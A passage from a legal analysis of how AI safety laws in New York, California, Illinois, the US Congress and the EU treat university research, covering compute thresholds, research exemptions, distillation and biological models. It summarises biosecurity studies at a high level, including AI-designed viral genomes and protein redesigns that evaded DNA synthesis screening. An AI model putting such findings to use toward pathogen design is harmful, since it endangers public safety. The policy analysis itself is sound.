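The gap is narrower for the largest AI companies. A company that has trained a frontier model is already a frontier developer and must report incidents involving "its frontier models", which arguably include models it has bought. The gap is widest for a company that has never trained one, such as a bank or a drug maker.

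The university might still have to publish a transparency report when it sells the model, because handing over a model for a company to use counts as deployment, and a commercial sale is hard to describe as academic research. After the sale, the model belongs to the company. If someone later stole the weights and people died as a result, the company would have no duty to report it, and the university could say that the model was no longer one of its own.

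The 2026 text mentions changes of ownership once, where it requires large frontier developers to renew their disclosure statements when ownership of a frontier model changes. If the seller is exempt and the buyer is not a frontier developer, neither has a statement to renew. The section also lets the state fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a required disclosure. But the act never defines "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file disclosures, so the fine probably does not apply to the buyer either.

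### Who would settle a dispute

The attorney general, Letitia James, enforces the main duties by suing for civil penalties. On 17 November 2026 she announced a unit to do this, called AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency, and it was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If she sued a university, it could raise the exemption as a defence, and a judge would decide whether the work was academic research. Only a university with enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer could face such a case. The act gives private parties no right to sue, so a rival company or an injured person could not bring the question to court under it.

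The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the rest of the system. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that DIGIT's first full-time employee would be its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT receives incident reports, and it opened its registration portal on 10 November. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A university that lost such a hearing could ask a state court to review the decision.

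DIGIT could settle many of these questions before anyone sues, because the act lets it make any rules needed to carry it out. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no such broad power. DIGIT could define academic research, say when a sponsored project qualifies, or explain what happens when a university starts selling a model. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have proposed any rule on the exemption. From 2028, it must also report every year to the governor and legislators, and the report may recommend changes to the act.

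DIGIT probably could not restore the transfer rule by itself. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state ban on indoor smoking because health officials had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. DIGIT may ask for additional reports, but treating a buyer as a developer would extend the act to people the legislature left out of its definitions.

Officials would first have to learn that a disputed project exists. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and Spangler reported that James's office had publicised a portal for technology workers who know of dangerous AI development. But Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections like California's. A graduate student who thought a supervisor was passing off a commercial project as research would have to rely on other laws for protection.

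### Applying the clause to the two cases

When a university and a company train a model together, the university's share of the work is exempt if it is academic research on AI models. The company still has its duties under the law, even if a professor is named on the project, because New York exempts universities, not research projects.

The company might avoid its obligations under the law by sharing the computing with the university. If each contributed exactly half of the 2 × 10^26 operations, neither would exceed the threshold by itself. The state would have a good counterargument, because the law defines "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". Together the partners would have used twice the threshold, and their group is not an accredited university. A court that accepted this argument would still have to decide who must file the group's reports,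 and the company is the only candidate because the university is exempt.

The partners could more easily avoid the transparency report by choosing who releases the model. If the university publishes the weights as part of its research, the university is exempt, and the company can say that it has deployed nothing. The company would still have to report critical safety incidents, because the model is also the company's. A large frontier developer would also keep most of its heavier duties. The public would therefore get no transparency report on the release, but the state would still receive most of the required reporting.

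The laboratory in the biology-model case does not need the exemption, because its model is so far below the threshold that a drug company's laboratory would have no obligations either. The 2025 and 2026 texts would treat the model differently only if it were much larger. The 2025 text covered any kind of AI model above its compute and cost thresholds, so the university would have needed the exemption for a large enough biological model. The 2026 text covers only foundation models, and a model that only designs proteins may not be one at any size, whoever trains it.

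## Size thresholds that leave universities out without naming them

California's SB 53 has no exemption for universities. It applies only to developers that train a frontier model, which takes more than 10^26 operations, and no university is known to have done that. In the act's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, legislators praised the state's "remarkable public and private universities" and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the act's definitions treat a university like any other developer. Illinois took the same approach, as did Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in the Great American AI Act, their federal discussion draft of June 2026.

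Under a size threshold, nobody has to decide what counts as academic research. But the law applies to a university once it trains a large enough model, and it doesn't cover smaller models, however hazardous they are.

### Who counts as a developer

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be a developer | A "person", with no definition | A "person", which seems to exclude government bodies | An "entity", with no definition |
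| Must the developer itself have used 10^26 operations? | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Revenue below which a developer has no duties | None | None | $50 million |
| Revenue above which heavier duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who risks a fine for breaching the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any frontier developer |
| Exemption for universities | No | No | No |

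An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold for heavier duties at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), raising it to $500 million was one of several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The change did little for research universities, because well over a hundred American universities take in more than $500 million a year, and Stanford's budget is close to $10 billion. SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues", but the ordinary meaning would include tuition, research grants and payments for patient care. The revenue of any hospital or company the university controls also counts.

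A private Californian university that trained a frontier model would therefore probably count as a large frontier developer, with all the heavier duties. A start-up with $400 million in sales that trained an identical model would only have to file the basic reports. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what an AI company can spend on safety, but most of a university's revenue is already committed to teaching, patient care and other research.

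It is less clear whether SB 53 covers public universities. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, limited "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, but SB 53 does not define the word. California courts do not always read it to include public bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under a law against false claims. The University of California could cite that case and its own unusual autonomy under the state constitution, although courts let the legislature apply general public-safety rules to the university. The state could reply that legislators dropped "nongovernmental" on purpose. The question may matter one day because SB 53 calls for CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, to be placed within the University of California if possible.

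Illinois kept the narrower definition. The list in the Illinois General Assembly's text ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", as New York's does, so the act probably doesn't cover the University of Illinois. It does cover Northwestern and the University of Chicago, which are private and each take in billions of dollars a year. Illinois comes close to exempting its public universities, apparently by accident.

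### The federal draft's revenue floor

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An organisation below that threshold would have no obligations under the Act, not even to report a critical safety incident.

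Hardly any university would benefit from the $50 million revenue floor. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, so a college with revenue below the floor would need a very large donation to pay for them. The floor would do more for young AI companies funded by investment, which does not count as revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

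The draft also defines "affiliate" to cover only control "through an intermediary", while the state acts cover direct control as well. Read literally, the draft would not count a subsidiary that a university owns directly as its affiliate, so the university could train a model through a new subsidiary with no revenue and stay below the floor. The omission is probably a drafting slip.

For a university above the floor, the draft is stricter than the state acts. Any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Large frontier developers would also need an audit every six months from a federally licensed organisation.

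The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. This would probably cover much of New York's RAISE Act, leaving the act's exemption for universities with little effect. If Columbia then trained a frontier model, it would be a large frontier developer under federal law, with more demanding duties than those it had been exempt from in New York.

The sponsors have since changed their approach in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. Its upper tiers depend on spending as well as revenue. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a large developer is an organisation with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A "very large" developer has more than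 $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

No university spends close to $1 billion a year on AI. Johns Hopkins spends more on research than any other American university, at roughly $4 billion across all fields. A spending test separates universities from AI companies much better than a revenue test, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone's work is academic. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. A university that trained a frontier model might still have the lowest tier's duties.

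The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### How far universities are from 10^26 operations

The largest academic language models with published sizes still used less than a tenth of the training compute needed to reach the thresholds. These compute estimates are again six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

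| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Project led from Stanford | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1% |
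| K2-65B (2024) | MBZUAI and partners | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 0.5% |

MBZUAI's two models show how quickly this can change. The second used about nine times as much computation as the first, which came out a year and a half earlier. Another ninefold increase would take K2 to almost half the threshold, and one more after that would take it well past.

A university's own machine is usually far too small to perform 10^26 operations in a practical amount of time. Marlowe, a cluster that Stanford opened to its researchers in 2024, has 248 H100 chips and would take about 26 years at half of peak speed. National machines could do it in months. The Swiss team trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer that ETH Zurich runs for the whole country. Alps has about 10,750 chips with the same peak speed as an H100, and together they would take seven months. Isambard-AI, at the University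 of Bristol, has about half as many and would take fourteen months. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has around 24,000 and would take a little over three months.

Real training runs often achieve less than half of peak speed, so these times are optimistic. But the acts count every "integer or floating-point" operation equally, regardless of precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so a team that trained mostly in 8-bit could reach the threshold in about half the time.

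Academics with access to the biggest machines therefore fall below the threshold mainly because they share those machines with other researchers. The team behind Apertus used up to 4,096 of Alps's chips, while climate scientists, physicists and others needed the rest. A government that wanted a national language model could give one team the whole machine for most of a year.

American national laboratories may reach the threshold first. In October 2025, Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois announced plans for two machines, one with 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the other with 100,000. These chips are more than twice as fast as H100s. At half of peak speed, the smaller machine would reach the threshold in a little over three months and the larger in about ten days. Argonne belongs to the federal government, but a company controlled by the University of Chicago operates it.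 That company is a "person" under the Illinois act and takes in more than $500 million a year. If it trained a frontier model, it would appear to be a large frontier developer, although it could argue that a state has no power to regulate work at a federal laboratory.

### Biological AI models

Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large general ones, applies most clearly to biology. Universities and nonprofit institutes build many of the best biological AI models, and most are tiny compared with frontier models.

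Evo 2 is among the largest biological models. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, built it with Nvidia and scientists at Stanford and the University of California. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula for training computation gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 1/45 of the state threshold. The team published the weights, the code and the training data. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about half as much computation, and the company openly released only a small version.

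Size is an even worse guide to usefulness among smaller models. ProteinMPNN, from the University of Washington, proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into a chosen shape. It has fewer than two million parameters, yet laboratories around the world use it. A compute threshold low enough to include ProteinMPNN would also include a large share of the AI models that students train.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to rank such tools by risk in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They chose 57 advanced tools from eight categories, including protein design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They scored each tool on how much it might help someone misuse biology and how easily that person could get and use it. Thirteen tools fell into the highest-concern group, and eight of those were fully open. In a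 separate survey of more than 360 biological models, Epoch AI found that only about 3 per cent had any safeguards.

The index scores the tools' potential for misuse, based on expert judgement about what they can do. Nobody tested whether the tools would help an attacker succeed, and scientists disagree about whether they would. In 2024, more than 170 protein design researchers signed voluntary commitments on the premise that the benefits of current tools far outweigh the potential for harm, including one to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences.

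A US National Academies committee found in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing AI tools could help design simple molecules such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. It also stressed that someone still has to make and test a design, which takes equipment and skill that software does not supply.

Two experiments later that year weakened parts of this argument. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to propose complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tried, 16 produced working viruses. The result shows that a model can write a complete, working viral genome, but not that it could do so for a human pathogen, because the team started from a small and very well studied virus.

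The other experiment tested the screening that the protein designers rely on. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and checked whether suppliers' software would flag them. Some programs missed many of the altered sequences. After an update, the programs detected about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to keep their function. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study revealed a weakness in screening but did not measure how dangerous the designs were.

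The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about skilled users than about novices. A trained biologist can judge and test a model's suggestions, which a beginner would struggle to do. General-purpose AI agents could narrow that gap by running specialised software, such as a biological model, for people who don't understand it. The state acts would then require reports from the frontier model's developer but not from the laboratory that built the biological model.

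Mistakes are difficult to correct once a model's weights are public. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, so the model performs poorly on them. Black, Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) tested this precaution in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and found that further training restored part of the missing ability, though the retrained model was only modestly better than chance on one prediction task. Arc cannot stop anyone who has the weights from attempting such retraining.

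Federal policy briefly had a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required reporting above 10^26 operations for most models and above 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about twenty. But the order applied this requirement to "companies", so it is doubtful whether a university laboratory would have had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2.

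Lowering the general threshold to Evo 2's level, 2 × 10^24 operations, would not solve the problem. The state acts would then cover Apertus and K2-V2, which have no special biological purpose, but still would not cover ProteinMPNN. A model trained only on DNA might also be exempt at any size, because it may not count as a foundation model.

California's review of the act's definitions is unlikely to bring most biological models under the act. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, with advice from academics and others. The statute requires the department to keep "frontier model" focused on foundation models at the frontier, and most biological models are neither foundation models nor at the frontier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed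 a provision in an earlier version that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the act covers.

### Distilled models

A developer can also get some of a large model's ability without paying for its training, by using the outputs of that "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" model. This is called distillation. If the student is a new model, the state acts count only the computation that went into it, because the teacher's training was not part of the student's "original training run".

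The saving can be very large. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), a mostly academic team that included Fei-Fei Li, further trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, each with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. On competition mathematics, the resulting model beat o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

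The s1 model is a modified version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, which had already taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. The acts would therefore add those operations to s1's total, but the sum would still be less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models copied its confident style much better than its factual accuracy. The models improved mainly on tasks that their training examples covered. These limits of distillation are somewhat reassuring about general ability, but much less so about a narrow hazardous skill, because someone who wanted that skill could choose training examples that cover it.

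The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer distilled it from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computing. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered distilled models that used less than one-twentieth of the computing set by the main threshold. The 2026 text, which follows California's definitions, has no such clause.

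The change made little difference to universities. Both texts exempted their academic research, and a project like s1 costs far less than $5 million. Under the 2025 text, a large developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company that distilled one model for $6 million would have had no duties either. The clause would mainly have stopped companies that already had duties from excluding their smaller models.

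### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has no compute threshold. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

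The Accord commits only the companies that signed it, so universities have no commitments under it, whatever they train. A list of companies is even easier to apply than a threshold because everyone knows who has signed. But the list has to be renegotiated whenever a new developer becomes important, and an academic partner of a signatory does not take on the signatory's commitments by working with it.

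### Applying thresholds to the two cases

The outcome of the joint-training case differs by jurisdiction. Suppose the university and the company worked in California and each supplied exactly half of the 2 × 10^26 operations. California's law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so neither partner would qualify. New York can treat the partners as a "group of persons acting in concert", but California's definitions have no such phrase. To cover them, California would have to argue that each partner used all the computation because each helped to direct the whole run.

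The Illinois act has the phrase, and it also depends less on what each partner supplied. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, which describes both partners fairly well. The federal draft does not mention the developer's own share. Under either text, a private university with several billion dollars in revenue would probably be a large frontier developer, with the same duties as its partner. Only the company could qualify under the FRONTIER Act's spending test.

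If the university did more than half the work, California would treat it as a large frontier developer and would not treat its company partner as a developer at all. The company could then sell a model for which the university had to write the safety framework.

The laboratory in the biology-model case is below every threshold, so it could train the model for about $2.2 million and publish the weights without telling any of the three states. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

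## The EU exemptions for scientific purpose and for work before release

The European Union's AI Act also uses compute thresholds, but the lower one is a thousandth of the American figure. Universities have already passed it, so the Act's research exemptions matter to existing academic projects. Article 2(6) exempts AI that exists only for scientific research, whoever makes it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. It is unclear whether either exemption still applies once a team uploads its model alongside a paper, as machine-learning researchers commonly do.

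### Academic models above the EU threshold

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls them a de facto standard because they show how the authorities intend to enforce the Act.

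Article 51 of the Act sets a second threshold, at 10^25 training operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model could do serious harm across the Union. The developer must then rebut the presumption or accept heavier duties. The Commission can also put a general-purpose model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains.

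Reaching the threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $112,000 at the rental price assumed earlier, and a laboratory with eight H100 chips could do it in ten months. All four academic language models compared earlier exceed this threshold, K2-65B by a factor of more than five and Apertus by a factor of 63. Apertus reached 63 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Swiss supercomputer Alps could perform in about three weeks at half of peak speed.

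The provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the market, must document the model for regulators, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. The Swiss team that released Apertus in September 2025 published documents for the EU Act with the weights, so it does not seem to have relied on a research exemption.

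Most academics adapt someone else's model. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) complain that fine-tuning might make a researcher a provider at some undefined point. The Commission's guidelines do suggest a threshold, treating people who modify a model as providers if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The s1 project's fine-tuning, which cost $14, was far below that threshold.

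### Research as the sole purpose

Article 2(6) of the Act, in its 2024 text, excludes AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". Under the Act, a system is a model combined with other components, such as a user interface, and putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including use by the organisation that built it. The article doesn't mention universities, so a company's laboratory can also rely on it, perhaps even for models the company uses only in-house. A university can't rely on it if the work has a second purpose.

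Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, apply the article to examples from medicine.

| Situation | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|
| A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research | Yes |
| A hospital's research unit builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and uses it in routine care | No |
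| A university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research | No |
| A hospital starts building a system to detect melanoma in patients, changes its mind, and finishes and uses it only for research | Unclear |

The third answer stops a company from escaping the Act by selling to universities, though it may seem harsh. Recital 25, as published online by the AI Act Explorer, supports it by keeping "any other AI system" used for research within the Act. The fourth case is harder. The hospital did not develop the system solely for research, so a literal reading denies the exemption, although the finished system is no more dangerous than the university's. Meszaros and colleagues think that result would be illogical.

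They also ask whether a model developed only for research loses its exemption retroactively if its developer later finds it commercially valuable. The Act's text gives little support for that. Selling the model would bring new duties, but the Act does not suggest that earlier experiments would become unlawful. The developer might still struggle to prove its original intent, especially if its grant application promised commercial benefits.

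Many laboratories build research tools on commercial models. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that the Act's exemption covers systems "or" models, so a system and its underlying model might have different status. A university's custom-built research assistant could then be exempt while the company that supplied the model kept all its duties. That would be reasonable, since the company sells the same model to other customers.

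Article 2(6) is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The duties for these models begin when someone places them on the market, and the Act defines "putting into service" only for systems. Taken literally, the exemption therefore requires a model to be put into service, which cannot happen to a model on its own. Recital 97 partly addresses this by treating a general-purpose model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

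Recital 109 is much more generous. It excludes people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties of providers and only encourages them to comply voluntarily. Pistillo objects that a recital cannot override an article, citing a line of EU court judgments. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, and Article 2(6) is unclear about general-purpose models, so a university defending itself would probably begin with Recital 109.

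### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research, and Meszaros and colleagues note that EU law has no harmonised definition. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, favours a broad definition that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. On that reading, a company team improving a training method could be doing scientific research.

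REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, is narrower. It distinguishes scientific research from research on products and processes, and gives each its own exemptions. Scientific research means experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than a tonne of a substance a year. Research on products and processes includes improving a manufacturing process or scaling it up in a pilot plant. Pistillo concludes that scale and purpose might also separate the two kinds of research in AI.

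Pistillo's examples of scientific research include "model organisms", which are models that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave for controlled experiments, and interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, which made their workings easier to follow. Pistillo classifies work on using chips more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in current systems as product-oriented.

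He also gives reasons to doubt both tests. A test based on scale would exclude an AI equivalent of the Large Hadron Collider, which is enormous but plainly scientific. A test based on purpose is hard to apply because a general finding about how models learn may shape the next commercial model. Erben and colleagues found it similarly hard to separate safety work from capability work.

The comparison with REACH is more convincing on purpose than on scale. Recital 25, like REACH but unlike the GDPR, contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. A tonnage limit works for chemicals because a small quantity can expose only a limited number of people. But a small model can be copied to any number of computers, so the scale of the experiment no longer limits the risk once the weights leave the laboratory.

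Legislators could have borrowed a test from EU copyright law, which defines a "research organisation" as, roughly, a university or institute that does research without profit or in the public interest. An organisation loses that status if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) connects this definition to AI research. The AI Act has no similar test, though one would be easier to apply to a partnership than a test of sole purpose. The legal scholar Liane Colonna has warned that companies could use the exemption for regulatory arbitrage, and a loose definition of research would make that easier.

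### Work before release

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. It applies equally to a doctoral project and a product a company plans to sell. Recital 25 adds that the developer must comply once the work results in a release.

This exemption may add little. The Act mainly regulates people who place AI on the market, put it into service or use it, and a team that is still developing a model has usually done none of these. Pistillo therefore argues that Article 2(8) is consistent with the Act's scope and not really an exception to it. In an article summarised by the University of Tübingen, where she is a law professor, Michèle Finck finds both exemptions ambiguous and hard to apply. She writes of a "lost research exemption" that may not give researchers the safe space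 legislators intended.

The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 words this exception slightly differently, limiting it to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. Wernick and Meding, two researchers at Tübingen, ask how building a prototype can ever count as a sole research purpose if the exemption in Article 2(6) doesn't cover product work.

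One duty does arise before release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training has finished. A team that plans to release the model could cite Article 2(8) as a reason to wait, but a court would probably apply Article 52 because it is more specific. A university that trained such a model only to study it, and never released it, would not be a provider, so it would not have to notify anyone.

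If thieves stole the weights of an unreleased research model from a European university, and people died as a result, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would not require the university to report it. California's duty to report critical safety incidents does cover unreleased models.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. To test a high-risk system this way, such as one used in hiring, policing or education, the developer normally needs an approved plan and the consent of the people involved. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a system that records conversations in a hospital room and sends them to a laboratory without showing the doctors anything. They think this may be real-world testing if the system's purpose is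 diagnosis, even though nobody acts on the output, but the exclusion may still apply if the team is only checking that the equipment works.

A general-purpose model fits this rule less well because it has no single intended purpose. Researchers who study an AI agent by letting it browse the live internet are clearly working outside the laboratory in the ordinary sense. But the Act's detailed procedure for real-world testing covers high-risk systems, so these researchers could lose the exclusion and still not know what they had to do.

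Early work can also cause problems later. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether a developer must check a trained model's compliance back to its origin, which they consider impossible in practice. But the provider of a general-purpose model must describe the training process and data when releasing the model. A research group that kept poor records during the exempt phase would have difficulty writing that description, even though it broke no rule while training the model.

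### Uploading a model with a paper

In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that publishing AI research in the normal way can bring it under the Act. They write that academics publish general-purpose models as well as work on recruitment, education and other areas that the Act treats as high-risk, and that even a small demonstration on a website can turn a model into a system.

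Researchers can be providers, because the term covers individuals, public authorities and other bodies as well as companies. A provider's duties begin when it places a model or system on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free of charge. Wernick and Meding conclude that uploading a model to GitHub or Hugging Face can count, because anyone in the Union can then download it. Recital 97 supports this reading by listing direct download among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market.

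Uploading a model for public download can end both of the AI Act's research exemptions. Article 2(6) mentions putting AI into service but not placing it on the market, so Wernick and Meding read it as covering a laboratory's own use and direct supply to a research partner. People can also use a downloaded model for anything, which makes it hard to argue that its sole purpose is research. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends at release. If the project is still under way, release can bring duties for the whole project earlier than planned. In American export control, by contrast, publication generally frees research from the rules.

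The argument is weakest on whether publishing a model is part of research. Wernick and Meding cite the Oxford dictionary's definition of research as systematic inquiry and suggest that uploading a model arguably falls outside it. But a dictionary is poor evidence of how a science works, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, encourages authors to publish models and code. Other scientists often can't check a result without them. A court that read Article 2(6) in light of the EU Charter's protection of research could decide that sharing a model is part of the scientific purpose.

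That court would still have to explain the wording of Article 2(6). Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, which suggests that legislators would have mentioned both in Article 2(6) if they had meant both. On the text alone, Wernick and Meding have the better reading.

The duties that follow depend on what the researchers upload. Most duties for high-risk AI apply to systems, so Wernick and Meding suggest that a team could publish only the weights, without an interface. Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the purpose its provider states, so a team that clearly limits the purpose to research can argue that its system is not high-risk. Many of these rules have not taken effect, since the Act will not fully apply until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). These options are not available for general-purpose models, because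 the duties apply to the model itself, regardless of its intended purpose.

The academics most exposed at present are therefore the few groups that train general models above 10^23 operations and publish them. Wernick and Meding judge it more than 50 per cent likely that the Act will influence research, mainly because the GDPR did. They concede that research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement, but they mainly fear that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing even when it would be lawful. In *The AI Act and its impact on Large Language Models*, Kamocki, Blochowiak and colleagues also expect that, despite the exclusion for science, the Act will have far-reaching implications for CLARIN, a European network that provides language data and tools to researchers.

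### What an open-source licence changes

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the Act's transparency rules for uses such as chatbots and deepfakes. The exemption for general-purpose models is narrower. A provider that publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information under such a licence need not prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

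A team like the one behind Apertus can manage those two duties. A copyright policy takes some legal advice, and researchers who want others to reproduce their work usually describe their data anyway. The concession does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. If the next version of Apertus used about 60 per cent more computing than the first, it would cross the threshold for systemic risk, and its developers would have every duty in the chapter.

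If a university publishes a model under a licence that permits only scientific research, the restriction supports the argument that research is the model's sole purpose. Wernick and Meding list such a restriction among the ways to limit a researcher's liability. But they also note that, under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model with a research-only licence is not open source. The university would therefore give up the fairly certain concession for open-source models in return for an uncertain research exemption. The guidelines do allow open-source licences to include some safety restrictions, such as a ban on uses that would put the public at significant risk.

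### Whether free academic release is commercial

The strongest objection to Wernick and Meding, which they take seriously, is that an academic who gives away a model is not engaged in commercial activity. If so, the university never places the model on the market and doesn't need an exemption for the upload. The Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules in general, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Officials judge this by how regularly someone supplies the goods, what the goods are like and what the supplier intends. A nonprofit can meet this test, but charities and hobbyists who supply something occasionally usually don't.

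A single model that a doctoral student uploads with a paper looks like occasional supply. A university institute looks much more like a business if it releases a new version every few months, supports its users and advertises the model to companies, even if it never charges anyone. Joint projects are even harder to classify, because one partner may want to publish a paper while the other wants to develop a product.

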